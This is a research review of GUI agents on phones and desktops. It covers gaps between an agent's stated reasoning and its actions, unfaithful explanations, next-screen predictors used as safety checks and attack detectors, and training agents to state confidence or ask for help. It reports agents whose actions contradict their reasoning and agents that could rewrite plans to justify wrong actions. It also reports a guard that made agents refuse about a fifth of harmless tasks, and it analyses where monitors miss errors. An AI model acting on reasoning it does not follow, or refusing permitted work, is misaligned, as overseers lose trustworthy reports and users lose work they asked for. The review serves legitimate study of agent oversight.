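In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often phone agents' actions differ from what their reasoning implies. They ran six agents on recorded steps from three collections of Android tasks and checked whether each action matched the recorded one. Another model then read the agent's reasoning, along with the screenshot and any history, and produced the action that the reasoning seemed to imply. The researchers also compared this action with the recorded one.

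An execution gap occurs when the reasoning implies the right action but the agent takes a wrong one. A reasoning gap occurs when the agent takes the right action after reasoning that implies a different one. Each cell gives the percentage of all steps with an execution gap, then the percentage with a reasoning gap.

| Agent | AITZ | CAGUI (Chinese apps) | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
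| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

Execution gaps are larger than reasoning gaps in 14 of the 18 cells. Some execution gaps are due to bad aim, since a click meant for the right control counts as a wrong action if it lands too far away.

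Dong and colleagues also compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl and report that both gaps shrank with size. They put the largest models' execution gap above 10%, but their table gives about 9% for both 7-billion versions, so these figures can't all come from the same test. The larger of the two GUI-Owl models has a smaller execution gap than the other on two collections but a bigger one on AITZ.

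The smaller gaps are uncertain because the evaluator makes errors. The evaluator was AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the six agents tested, and it agreed with human annotators on 77–94% of the steps where two annotators agreed with each other. Suppose an agent always does what its reasoning says and is right on 70 of 100 steps. If the evaluator misjudges the reasoning on one step in ten, it will report seven reasoning gaps and three execution gaps that don't exist.

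AgentCPM may also have filled in other agents' vague reasoning with its own knowledge. On CAGUI, which is unfamiliar to those agents, AgentCPM takes the right action 91% of the time, so it may work out the right action from the screenshot even when an agent's reasoning is vague. The agent then gets credit for reasoning it never did. This could account for part of the large execution gaps on CAGUI, which Dong and colleagues attribute to difficulty in applying sound reasoning to unfamiliar screens.

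One published example of a reasoning gap is milder than the term suggests. The agent is trying to leave the health section of the New York Times app. It writes that it will click the back button in the top left corner, but it presses the phone's own back key, which matches the recorded action. The reasoning is scored as wrong, presumably because it describes a different button.

In the museum, the agent's reasoning and its action would both be wrong, so the mistake would not count toward either gap. Based on the published rates, 64–77% of the agents' wrong actions on AndroidControl followed reasoning that was also scored as wrong. The score also doesn't depend on what the agent writes about a control's function. If the recorded action were a click on the tray, an agent could write "I will click the tray to print the record" and still be scored as having reasoned correctly.

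### Mismatch as a warning

In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action predicts an error. For each of 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B, they had three larger models turn the agent's reasoning into an action 32 times each, then compared the majority choice with the agent's actual action.

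| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Action matches reasoning | 5,531 | 1,976 |
| Action doesn't match | 456 | 2,037 |

The agent was right 74% of the time when its action matched its reasoning and 18% of the time when it didn't. A harness that flagged every mismatch would catch 51% of the wrong actions and interrupt 8% of the right ones, for an AUROC of about 0.72. This signal is useful, but it requires 96 extra answers per step and misses the other 49% of wrong actions, which matched the agent's reasoning.

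Some of the signal may come from the larger models. If the agent writes "click the search icon" and misses, a model with better aim will click somewhere else, and the mismatch shows that the agent aimed badly. Qu and colleagues classified 108 mismatches, of which 40 involved the wrong target and 66 the wrong type of action.

The same study has evidence that the written reasoning helps to determine the action. The models' actions varied more when they reasoned afresh each time than when they did not reason. When Qu and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and regenerated only the action, the models made nearly the same choice each time on most steps. But the reasoning can influence a click just as much when its description of the tray is false.

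Agents don't always act on the plans they state. In *PACT*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) selected 23 phone screens on which their baseline agent had stated a correct plan but then issued a command to launch an app. When they gave the agent its own plan again, it took the right action on only 13 of the screens. After they trained it to favour the correct action following its own plan, it took the right action on all 23.

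Cai and colleagues warn against rewarding an agent only for agreement between its plan and its action, because it can learn to adapt the plan to justify a wrong action. They also compared two trained versions on 24 difficult screens where both did what they said they would. One had a correct plan on 13 screens and the other on 18.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that an agent's output be based on the screen and the instruction, and that its action follow its reasoning. The agent in the museum meets only the second requirement.

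### What explanations of images leave out

Research on image description gives a better idea of whether a model's reasoning reflects the evidence it is given. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) gave five models line drawings with varying amounts of colour. Each model stated what share of an object had to be a given colour for it to call the object that colour, and then named the object's colour. In one case, GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50% and noted that an apple was "predominantly white", but still answered "red".

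GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases with objects that have a typical colour, though this seems to be the rate at the worst levels of colouring, not an average. When asked directly, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the coloured share accurately, so misperceiving the colouring wasn't the reason. All five models followed their rules better for plain shapes, which have no typical colour.

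The 173 people who took the same test also broke their stated rules, especially when about half the object was coloured, but the object's typical colour didn't affect how often they did so. A familiar icon might influence an agent the way the apple influenced the models. The agent could write that it will go by what the screen shows, then act on what the icon means in other programs.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find out whether an explanation mentions what mattered. The researchers removed one object from a picture and measured how far the probabilities of a model's possible answers moved:

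$$\text{shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$ for the original picture, and $p'_k$ is its probability for the edited one. For the tray icon, suppose a model gives "download" 0.8 and "archive" 0.2, and erasing the arrow changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. The shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the model's explanation never mentions the arrow, it omits something that strongly affected the answer.

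The researchers tested eight open models on everyday photographs. The models' explanations sometimes omitted an object whose removal from the photograph changed the answer a great deal, and mentioned objects whose removal hardly mattered. Explanations written after the answer tracked these effects better than reasoning written before it, which is a concern for computer-use agents because they usually reason first. Some of the apparent omissions may be errors in the test, because a manual check found the image edit and its description correct in only 88% of sampled cases.

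*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can reach correct answers through descriptions that the image doesn't support, and can also describe an image faithfully and then answer wrongly. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the visual steps in models' reasoning were often unfaithful. The paper attributes this to training that rewards models for including such steps whether or not the steps are correct.

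None of these experiments measures how often agents confabulate about unfamiliar controls. The phone studies checked which action the reasoning called for, but not whether it described the control correctly. The image studies used everyday objects and scenes. The free-form questions in GUI Knowledge Bench come closer to measuring confabulation, but a wrong answer could be a confabulation or a reasonable guess.

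### Three explanations of one star

Suppose the museum's user asks the agent to bookmark record 214. The only likely control is the star, which has no caption. In this program, it puts the record on the museum's public homepage. Before allowing a click, the harness asks the agent three separate times what the star does, and gets these answers:

- It adds the record to your favourites.
- It features the record on the museum's homepage.
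- It marks the record as checked by a curator.

The agent might click the star after any of these answers, because nothing else on the toolbar looks like a bookmark. Ten sampled clicks would then all land on it, and SafeGround would accept the click. The differing explanations show uncertainty that can't be seen in the clicks, which gives the harness a good reason to hover over the star or ask the user, but they don't show which answer is right. The harness also has to compare the explanations by meaning instead of wording, since "adds to favourites" and "bookmarks" describe the same function.

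If two answers are "favourites" and one is "homepage", the majority is weak evidence of the control's function. A model that guesses at random among three equally likely functions will split two to one two-thirds of the time, and all three of its answers will agree one time in nine.

Three matching answers are better evidence of a settled belief, but the belief may come entirely from other programs, where a star often means favourites. The answers may also match because the user asked for a bookmark and the model describes the control that the task requires, much as a model in ConflictGUI accepted the user's false description of the AC button. To check this, the harness could prompt the model about the star without mentioning the task. If the answer changes, the earlier explanation probably came from the request rather than the icon.

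### What a reviewer can do with an explanation

An explanation is most useful when it makes a claim that somebody can check. For example, a curator would immediately see that "the star adds the record to your favourites" is false. If the control has a name in the accessibility tree, the harness can also compare that name with the explanation.

A new volunteer at the museum couldn't check the claim from memory and might assume it reflects knowledge because it is fluent. The explanation could then do harm, because the volunteer might have stopped to look up the strange icon if the agent had clicked it without explanation. Dong and colleagues worry that users will approve harmful actions because the reasoning sounds plausible, although their experiments didn't test how users respond.

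The agent can't reliably replace the reviewer, because its review may rest on the same misreading, as the failed self-checks in *OSWorld-Science* did. Asking the agent what on the screen supports its explanation may work better. If it cites a "Favourites" label beside the star, the volunteer can look for the label. If it replies that stars usually mean favourites, the volunteer at least knows it is guessing.

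## Can predicting the next screen expose a misunderstanding?

An agent's prediction of what the screen will show after a click is easier to check than its explanation of a control, because the actual result appears as soon as the agent clicks. GUI world models make such predictions as pictures, descriptions, code that draws the screen, or lists of numbers.

A harness can predict the result of a click beforehand and reject the click if that result doesn't fit the user's request. It can also compare the prediction with the screen that appears after the click and treat a mismatch as a sign of misunderstanding. Checking before the click can prevent harm, while checking afterwards can at best stop the agent from building on its mistake.

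### One misread menu item

Suppose the museum's user has filtered the list of records and asks the agent to show all the records again. The Record menu has a "Clear" item that empties the form of the open record, number 214, and saves the result. The agent believes that this item clears the filter.

A predictor that models the program correctly would predict a blank form and a list that is still filtered. That result clearly isn't what the user asked for, so the harness can stop the click. If the predictor makes the same mistake as the agent, it would predict the full list, and the click would go ahead.

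After the click, the situation is reversed. The accurate predictor expected the blank form, so comparing its prediction with the screen shows no mismatch. The comparison does show a mismatch for the mistaken prediction, but by then the contents of record 214 are gone.

| | Predictor knows what "Clear" does | Predictor shares the agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the click | Harness stops the click | Click goes ahead |
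| Comparison after the click | No alarm | Alarm, but the record is already blank |

Comparing the predicted screen with the actual one after the click therefore tests the predictor's understanding, not the agent's. To test the agent's, the harness has to log what the agent expects, for example "The list will show all records", and compare that with the new screen. If the harness also has an accurate predictor, it can compare the agent's expectation with the predictor's before the click and catch the misreading while the record is still intact.

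An accurate prediction of the next screen can still fail to expose a misunderstanding if the agent interprets the prediction itself. An agent that wrongly thinks a solid tray icon means a finished download would take a predicted image of that icon as a sign of success. A prediction in words, such as "the record is now archived", leaves less room for this mistake.

### Choosing among predicted results

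*Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage predictor for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. First, a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, takes the screenshot and the proposed action and describes what will change, such as a dialog opening. An image-editing model then alters the screenshot to match the description. Most of an Office screen stays the same after a click, so the first model only has to describe what changes.

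The researchers trained both models on 2,876 recorded steps. GPT-5 had written descriptions for these steps from the screenshots before and after each action. The researchers then refined the first model by rewarding descriptions that were accurate about parts of the interface, such as the ribbon and side panes, and penalising those that were too long or too short.

In the test, an agent proposes five actions, sees the predicted result of each and chooses one. In one example, the agent has to add a password to an Excel workbook, and the predicted screens lead it to choose "Protect Workbook" rather than "Title". The table gives the percentage of 339 steps on which the agent's choice matched the recorded action.

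| Agent | No prediction | Description | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0 | 41.0 | 41.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 46.3 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 36.5 |

Guan and colleagues call this measure task completion, but it scores single steps, so it doesn't show whether the agents would finish more whole tasks. Predicted pictures of the next screen raised every agent's score by two to ten steps out of 339. The smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance, and all four agents are old models. The recorded action was also missing from the five candidates on 34–47% of steps, which limited how much prediction could help.

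Agents did worse with both a predicted description and a predicted picture than with the picture alone. The researchers suggest that the two sometimes contradict each other, or that the errors in each add up.

They also report that structural changes, such as a drop-down menu appearing, mattered more to the agents than precise visual detail. An open menu changes what the agent can do next, whereas a slightly wrong icon usually doesn't. As evidence, they say their pictures helped agents more than GPT-Image-1.5's did, despite being less visually faithful. But they give no figure for the correlation, and their table of visual quality doesn't include GPT-Image-1.5. Descriptions also convey structure, yet they helped every agent less than pictures did. And visual detail does matter in the museum, where the tray icon's appearance is the only visible sign of what clicking it has done.

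The training data may matter more for exposing misunderstandings. The researchers kept only steps from successful runs and removed those that left the screen unchanged. The data therefore probably included few misguided clicks, and none without a visible effect. The predictor would need to predict the results of such clicks to reveal that an agent has misread a control.

### Predicting danger

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction to stop phone agents from doing harm. It first vets the user's request. Then, before each action, a model describes the screen the action would produce and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the run. The check takes about 1.7 seconds per step.

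The paper tests SeerGuard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. Its risk-cost score weights the share of high-risk tasks completed at 0.8 and the share of low-risk tasks refused at 0.2, so lower is better. SeerGuard reduced the score from 0.301 to 0.145 for GPT-5.1, from 0.368 to 0.180 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.347 to 0.135 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's scores at several weightings. Each cell shows the rate without and with SeerGuard.

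| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37 → 13 | 92 → 65 | 1 → 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 → 16 | 93 → 69 | 0 → 26 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43 → 13 | 42 → 34 | 0 → 17 |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the high-risk completions, but the agents then refused around a fifth of the low-risk tasks.

It is unclear how much of this protection comes from better prediction. The Qwen agent's risk-cost score fell to 0.170 even with the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B as the guard instead of the specially trained model. In a separate test of recognising risky runs, a model trained only to predict phone screens did worse than the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed risks and false alarms, was 0.594, compared with 0.667 for the ordinary model and 0.723 for SeerGuard's. Training to predict the next screen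 evidently didn't enable the model to recognise dangerous results.

SeerGuard also checks for danger, not misunderstanding. In its published procedure, the check on each action receives the screen and the action but not the user's request. It might flag "Clear" for destroying data, but it couldn't detect that the agent had chosen a harmless wrong item, such as one that sorts the list.

### Comparing the prediction with what happened

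Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, make the comparison after the action. Their predictor, LGWM, predicts the next screen's embedding instead of drawing the screen. Once the action has happened, LGWM encodes the real screen and measures how far the two embeddings point in different directions:

$$q = 1 - \cos(\hat{z}, z).$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the predicted embedding and $z$ the observed one. If the prediction is (0.6, 0.8) and the observation is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.04. If the observation is instead (0.8, −0.6), the score is 1, which means a much greater surprise.

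The researchers trained LGWM on 1.85 million real transitions, about three-quarters of them from Android phones. No one had to label these, because the next screen is the correct answer. The researchers gave the parts of the screen that the action changed eight times as much weight as the rest, because otherwise the model could do well by copying the background.

The test measures how well a detector spots attacks. A login screen is normal after a tap on "Sign in" but suspicious after a tap on "View order". Each of 222 login screens appears twice, once after the action that led to it and once after an unrelated action. The two copies are identical, so a detector that looks only at the screen can't score above an AUROC of 0.5. LGWM reached 0.987 and took 17 milliseconds per decision.

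Two predictors that write code to draw the next screen scored 0.885 and 0.870 when Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether their drawings matched the real screen, but they took more than 90 seconds per transition. Gemini scored 0.995 when asked directly whether the result fitted the action. LGWM's advantage over a strong general model is therefore its speed and lower cost, which make it practical to check every step.

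These attacks make the interface behave abnormally, but when an agent misreads "Clear", the program works normally and an accurate predictor's forecast matches the next screen. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say the same score can flag missed actions and unexpected dialogs, but they don't test this.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to misread controls. They predicted the next screen from the recorded action and from a different one, then checked which prediction was closer to the real next screen. The prediction from the recorded action was closer 89% of the time when the other action was of a different type, but only 80% of the time when it was a tap on a different target. When the other action was the same tap moved by 5% of the screen, the figure fell to 62%, where chance is 50%. The 62% is hard to interpret because some of the shifted taps probably stayed on the same control.

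Small changes may also barely affect the score. LGWM divides the screen into 512 patches. If the tray icon filled one patch and every patch counted equally, a completely wrong prediction for that patch would lower the similarity by only about 0.002. The average similarity between LGWM's predictions and the real next screens was 0.618, so ordinary prediction errors would obscure such a small drop.

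A large mismatch doesn't necessarily mean something is wrong, either, because a notification can produce as large a mismatch as an attack. The size of the mismatch separated harmful surprises from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.513, about chance. A small classifier trained on the direction of the mismatch reached 0.953. However, the harmful examples all ended on credential prompts, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those screens.

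### When the screen doesn't determine the result

Sometimes the current screen doesn't contain enough information to predict the next one. A paste command inserts whatever the user last copied, and a blank document doesn't show what that was. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) calls this problem state aliasing and tests it with 800 pairs of runs in Android apps. The two runs in a pair reach identical screens and take the same next action, but get different results.

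In one pair, the runs copy different text, then open the same blank note and paste. In another, one run moves a file while the other cancels the move, and both then search for the file in the destination folder. Other pairs depend on the order of a music queue or the time left on a timer.

A predictor passes a pair only if it gets both results right. With just the screen and the action, it receives the same input for both runs, so it has no basis for predicting different results. The paper expresses this as

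$$\min_q \sum_{b \in \{A,B\}} \pi_b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_b \,\|\, q) > 0.$$

$P_A$ and $P_B$ are the true probabilities of each next screen in the two runs, $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are how common the runs are, and $q$ is the single forecast used for both. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty for using that forecast instead of the true probabilities. If the runs are equally common and each always produces the same screen, but the two screens differ, the best forecast gives each screen a probability of 0.5. The average penalty is then ln 2, or about 0.69, and no improvement in the predictor can reduce it.

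The researchers tested two existing predictors, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, with increasing amounts of information. The table gives the percentage of pairs passed, averaged over the four kinds of hidden state.

| Information supplied | Code2World-8B | gWorld-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and action | 0 | 0 |
| Also the full history of the run | 13 | 15 |
| Also the hidden state, inferred from the history | 79 | 81 |
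| Also the true hidden state | 91 | 94 |

The history contained the clues, but the predictors could seldom use them directly. A separate small model, trained for the task, read the history and wrote down the hidden state. A fixed program then worked out what that state implied for the action and passed the result to the predictor. Adding these steps corrected most of the failures. For a paste, the predictor in effect received the text that would appear and only had to draw it. The improvement is therefore good evidence that missing information caused the failures, but weaker evidence that the predictors can reason from a hidden state.

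The benefit in ordinary phone tasks was small. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, GPT-5.4 completed 56.0% of tasks on its own, 58.6% with Code2World, and 60.3% with both Code2World and the inferred state. The last increase was about two tasks.

A mismatch after pasting may therefore occur because the agent forgot what was on the clipboard, even if it knows exactly what the paste command does. Hidden state can also conceal a real mistake. Clicking the museum's tray takes record 214 off the public website, but the cataloguing program doesn't display that website. Many of the mistakes Hu and colleagues studied became visible only much later, so comparing screens right after the click would often have missed them.

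### When the predictor shares the false belief

The check before a click fails if the predictor makes the same mistake as the agent. This can happen because both may have learned from common programs in which "Clear" clears a filter, and they may even be versions of the same model. SeerGuard's predictor is a Qwen3-VL-8B with further training, and one of the agents it guards is also Qwen3-VL-8B. SeerGuard reduced that agent's high-risk completions at least as much as those of the other two agents, so the shared origin did no obvious damage. But those tasks test risks such as harmful messages and payments, not unfamiliar controls.

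A predictor can expose an agent's misunderstanding only if it is right about the controls the agent misreads, and average accuracy doesn't measure that. SeerGuard's predictor answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70% for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and 83% for people. Suppose a predictor is right about 76 of 100 controls, and the agent misreads 10 of the 100. If their errors are unrelated, the predictor should be right about seven or eight of those ten. But a predictor with the same 76% accuracy could make the same mistakes as the agent on all ten and catch none of them.

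A developer would need to know how accurate the predictor is on the controls that the agent misreads, and the results above don't include that figure. The ConClick study found that different models often click the same wrong element, which is a reason to expect the predictor to get some of those controls wrong too.

The risk is probably greatest in new software, where the predictor has to guess from the programs it was trained on. Guan and colleagues trained and tested on the same three Office programs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested on new runs, but didn't separate new apps from familiar ones. *The GUI Is Not the State* tests transfer across applications, but only for the small model that infers hidden state. That model was right 80% of the time, compared with 85% in tests with long histories or distracting events. The drop suggests that changing applications makes inference harder, but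 it doesn't show how well a predictor handles a button it has never seen.

A predictor could still be useful in new software if it indicated when its predictions were uncertain. For "Clear", it might assign a probability of 0.5 each to a blank form and an unfiltered list, and the harness could then ask the user. But LGWM, SeerGuard, and the predictor from Guan and colleagues each return one prediction per action, without estimating its reliability. If a predictor writes descriptions, a harness could sample several for the same action and check whether they disagree. As with repeated clicks, this would reveal uncertainty but not a confident mistake.

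Predictors can also fail by predicting almost no change. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* that models that generate whole screens sometimes return something close to the current screen, especially when the real change is large. Such a prediction would make "Clear" look harmless before the click, and would then make any large change look like a mismatch, even one the agent intended. To prevent this, they train the predicted embedding to be close to that of the real next screen and far from that of the current one.

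In their system, the agent's confidence determines whether the world model rescores the proposed actions. This saves time, but if the world model doesn't rescore high-confidence actions, it can't catch the misreadings the agent is most confident about.

A failed prediction can at least improve the next one. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves its highest level for world models that revise themselves when their predictions fail. In the museum, an agent that learned what "Clear" does this way would erase the contents of one record. If the harness can open a spare copy of the catalogue, the agent can try "Clear" there first.

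## Can agents be trained to ask or abstain when unsure?

Most of the signals covered so far come from agents that weren't trained to produce them. Even ConflictGuard, which made agents stop more often, steered them without retraining. Researchers who retrain agents have tried to teach them to state a confidence that matches their success rate, to ask at the right moment, and to act correctly on the answer. An agent can learn one of these skills without the others. For example, the agent in the museum might ask whether the user wants a file or a printout, be told "a file", and still click the tray.

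### Rewarding accurate confidence

In *HyperClick*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to state a confidence with every click. The model made eight attempts at each training screenshot, and training made the attempts that earned more than the average reward of the eight more likely. An attempt earned reward for using the right format, landing inside the target's box, and stating a suitable confidence.

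The suitable confidence depends on where the click lands. Inside the box, it follows a Gaussian curve around the centre $(\mu_x, \mu_y)$:

$$T(x, y) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x-\mu_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-\mu_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right).$$

$T$ is zero outside the box, so the researchers call the Gaussian truncated. In the best version, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are a quarter of the box's width and height. If the museum's tray is 40 pixels wide, the target is 1 at the tray's centre, 0.61 10 pixels to the right of the centre, and 0.14 at the middle of the right edge.

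The reward for a stated confidence $c$ is one minus a Brier penalty:

$$R = 1 - (c - T)^2.$$

A wrong click at 0.9 confidence has a penalty of 0.9² = 0.81 and earns 0.19, while one at 0.3 confidence has a penalty of 0.09 and earns 0.91. Low confidence raises the penalty when the click is good. A hit at the exact centre has a penalty of 0.49 at 0.3 confidence and 0.01 at 0.9. If an agent hits the centre half the time and misses the box otherwise, its average penalty is 0.41 if it always states 0.9, 0.29 if it states 0.3, and 0.25 if it states 0.5. The separate reward for hitting the box is necessary in principle, because without it an agent could earn the full confidence reward by clicking a blank area and stating zero confidence.

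HyperClick-7B had the highest accuracy in the paper's comparison on six of seven click benchmarks, with scores from 25.7% on UI-Vision to 93.7% on ScreenSpot-v2. The confidence reward contributed little to this accuracy. On ScreenSpot-Pro, all the reward combinations the researchers tried scored between 47.5% and 48.2%, a difference of about 11 tasks out of 1,581.

The effect on stated confidence was much larger. This table gives the percentage of correct clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, overall and then among clicks above each level of stated confidence.

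| Model | All clicks | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.2 | 37.6 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 24.8 | 24.7 |
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3 | 70.6 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HyperClick-7B | 48.2 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 78.7 |

The untrained Qwen model's high confidence was almost no guide to whether a click was right. When HyperClick's 7B model stated confidence above 0.95, it was right 79% of the time, so a harness could usefully filter clicks by this number. But the table doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the confidence is well calibrated, since 21% of those clicks were wrong. If anything, training should have made the model underconfident, because the target is below full confidence even for a hit that is off-centre.

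HyperClick's training also labels clicks by position, so it can reward complete confidence in a click on a control that the agent has misread.

### Training on how the task ends

A label based on the final outcome could catch that mistake, because the museum's run fails if no file arrives. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used such labels to train Qwen2.5-7B. At every step, the agent states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. The Brier penalty compares this number with 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

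The tasks are household chores simulated in text (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and shopping in a simulated online store (WebShop). None involves reading screenshots. The table shows how well stated confidence predicts success on recorded attempts, measured by AUROC. It also gives the AUROC of a simple predictor that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Tasks | Before training | After training | Step number and length only | After training, with their effect removed |
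|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The simple predictor beats the trained confidence on two of the three sets, probably because failing attempts run longer, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found in ALFWorld. The last column is therefore the fairest measure of what the agent learned. Its values are well above chance, whereas the untrained agent's confidence falls to between 0.479 and 0.534 after the same correction.

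Training on live attempts in ALFWorld reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering task success. But the agent mainly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In the museum, such an agent might learn that its attempts to download records usually fail and warn the user before starting. It might still not connect the failures to the tray.

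The labels partly explain this. Suppose a failed run has five steps, each at a confidence of 0.9, and only the last one, the click on the tray, was a mistake. All five steps receive the same penalty of 0.81, including the harmless one that opened the record. Only a comparison over many runs could show that failure is associated with the click on the tray and not with the other steps.

This training also changed the agent's token probabilities. Before training, token entropy predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did. Afterwards, the entropy's AUROC was 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, so the agent tended to assign its tokens higher probability on steps that led to failure. A harness that relied on token probabilities before such training would need a new check afterwards.

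### Learning when to ask

A confidence score helps only if something happens when it is low. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Kairos*, trained a phone agent to hand a step over to a person whenever its own score falls below a threshold. They first had the agent OS-Atlas-Pro-7B attempt 1,000 instructions in about a dozen apps. At each step, GPT-4o chose an action of its own and scored the agent's action from 1 to 5. The researchers checked and refined these records, then trained the agent to write a score after each action. In use, a score below 4 triggers a handover, whatever the step would do. (How costly an error must be to justify a question is a separate matter.)

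On 200 test runs, OS-Kairos completed 88.2% of tasks, compared with 14.3% for the original agent and 55.9% for that agent after ordinary training on the same data. But whenever OS-Kairos handed over a step, the test filled in the recorded correct action. An agent that handed over every step would therefore score 100%, so the success rate is hard to interpret without the number of handovers.

The paper doesn't state how often the user would have to step in, but its other figures allow an estimate. By GPT-4o's scores, the agent chose correctly between acting and handing over on 86.9% of steps. It was right to act alone on 96.4% of the steps it kept, and more than 70% of its handovers were necessary. These figures imply that it handed over at least 36% of all steps, and that needless handovers made up 11–13% of all steps. The paper's verbal definitions of these measures conflict, so this calculation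 follows its formulas. With about five steps per task, the user would have to step in about twice per task, and needlessly in roughly every second task.

Cheng and colleagues also ran 50 tasks on real phones. The original agent completed 26% of them alone. OS-Kairos completed 70% when a person took over the difficult steps, but only 32% when GPT-4o did. GPT-4o completed 36% alone, so knowing when to ask was of little use unless the helper could do the difficult steps.

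The training scores are GPT-4o's ratings of each action, so they can reinforce an agent's misreading of a control. If GPT-4o also misread the museum's tray as a control for downloading records, it would give the click a 5. Unless the researchers caught the error when checking the training records, the agent would learn to make the mistake with full confidence.

*VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to ask a question instead of handing over the device. The agent first decides whether the scene on the screen is normal or untrustworthy. It acts right away in a normal scene, but otherwise asks the user a question and reads the answer before acting. In one example, the agent asks about an unexpected dialog and the user tells it to click "CLOSE".

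The data consist of 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, websites and desktop programs, about 60% of them untrustworthy. Annotators provided the correct action for every screenshot, and also a question and answer for each untrustworthy one. The table shows the percentage of correct actions for Qwen2.5-VL-32B before and after training. The number of test screenshots of each kind can be worked out from the reported percentages.

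| Scene | Test screenshots | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several choices would fit the request | 42 | 9.5 | 47.6 |
| The request lacks information | 14 | 14.3 | 73.2 |
| Something has gone wrong, such as a lost connection | 22 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| The action is sensitive, such as sharing a location | 27 | 77.8 | 94.1 |
| Normal | 82 | 61.0 | 70.1 |

The paper reports an overall score of 73.8% for the trained agent, but these results average 70.4% when weighted by the number of screenshots. Both figures are well above the 54.0% scored by the best untrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Some of the improvement comes from the answers to the trained agent's questions, because the untrained models could not ask what to do.

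Needless questions are harder to count here than for OS-Kairos. Wu and colleagues report how often the agent identifies the kind of scene correctly, which doesn't separate needless questions from other mistakes. A 7B version identified 80.2% of scenes correctly, compared with 47–61% for untrained models. Any number of its 37 mistakes, from none to all, could be normal scenes that it took for untrustworthy ones. If all 37 were, it would have asked needlessly in 45% of the normal scenes.

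### Using the answer

A comparison of training schedules for VeriOS uses two training examples from each screenshot. In one, the agent has to identify the scene and write the question. In the other, it receives the question and answer and has to choose the action. One schedule presents both examples for a screenshot together. Another goes through all the examples of one type and then all those of the other in each pass through the data.

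The 7B agents trained on the two schedules judged scenes equally well, at 80.2%. But the agent that saw the examples together chose the right action 57.2% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the other. A benchmark that scored only whether the agent asked at the right moment would give them the same score. For the 32B model, the gap was much smaller, at 69.0% against 66.8%, so larger models may need less help connecting their judgment of a scene to the right action.

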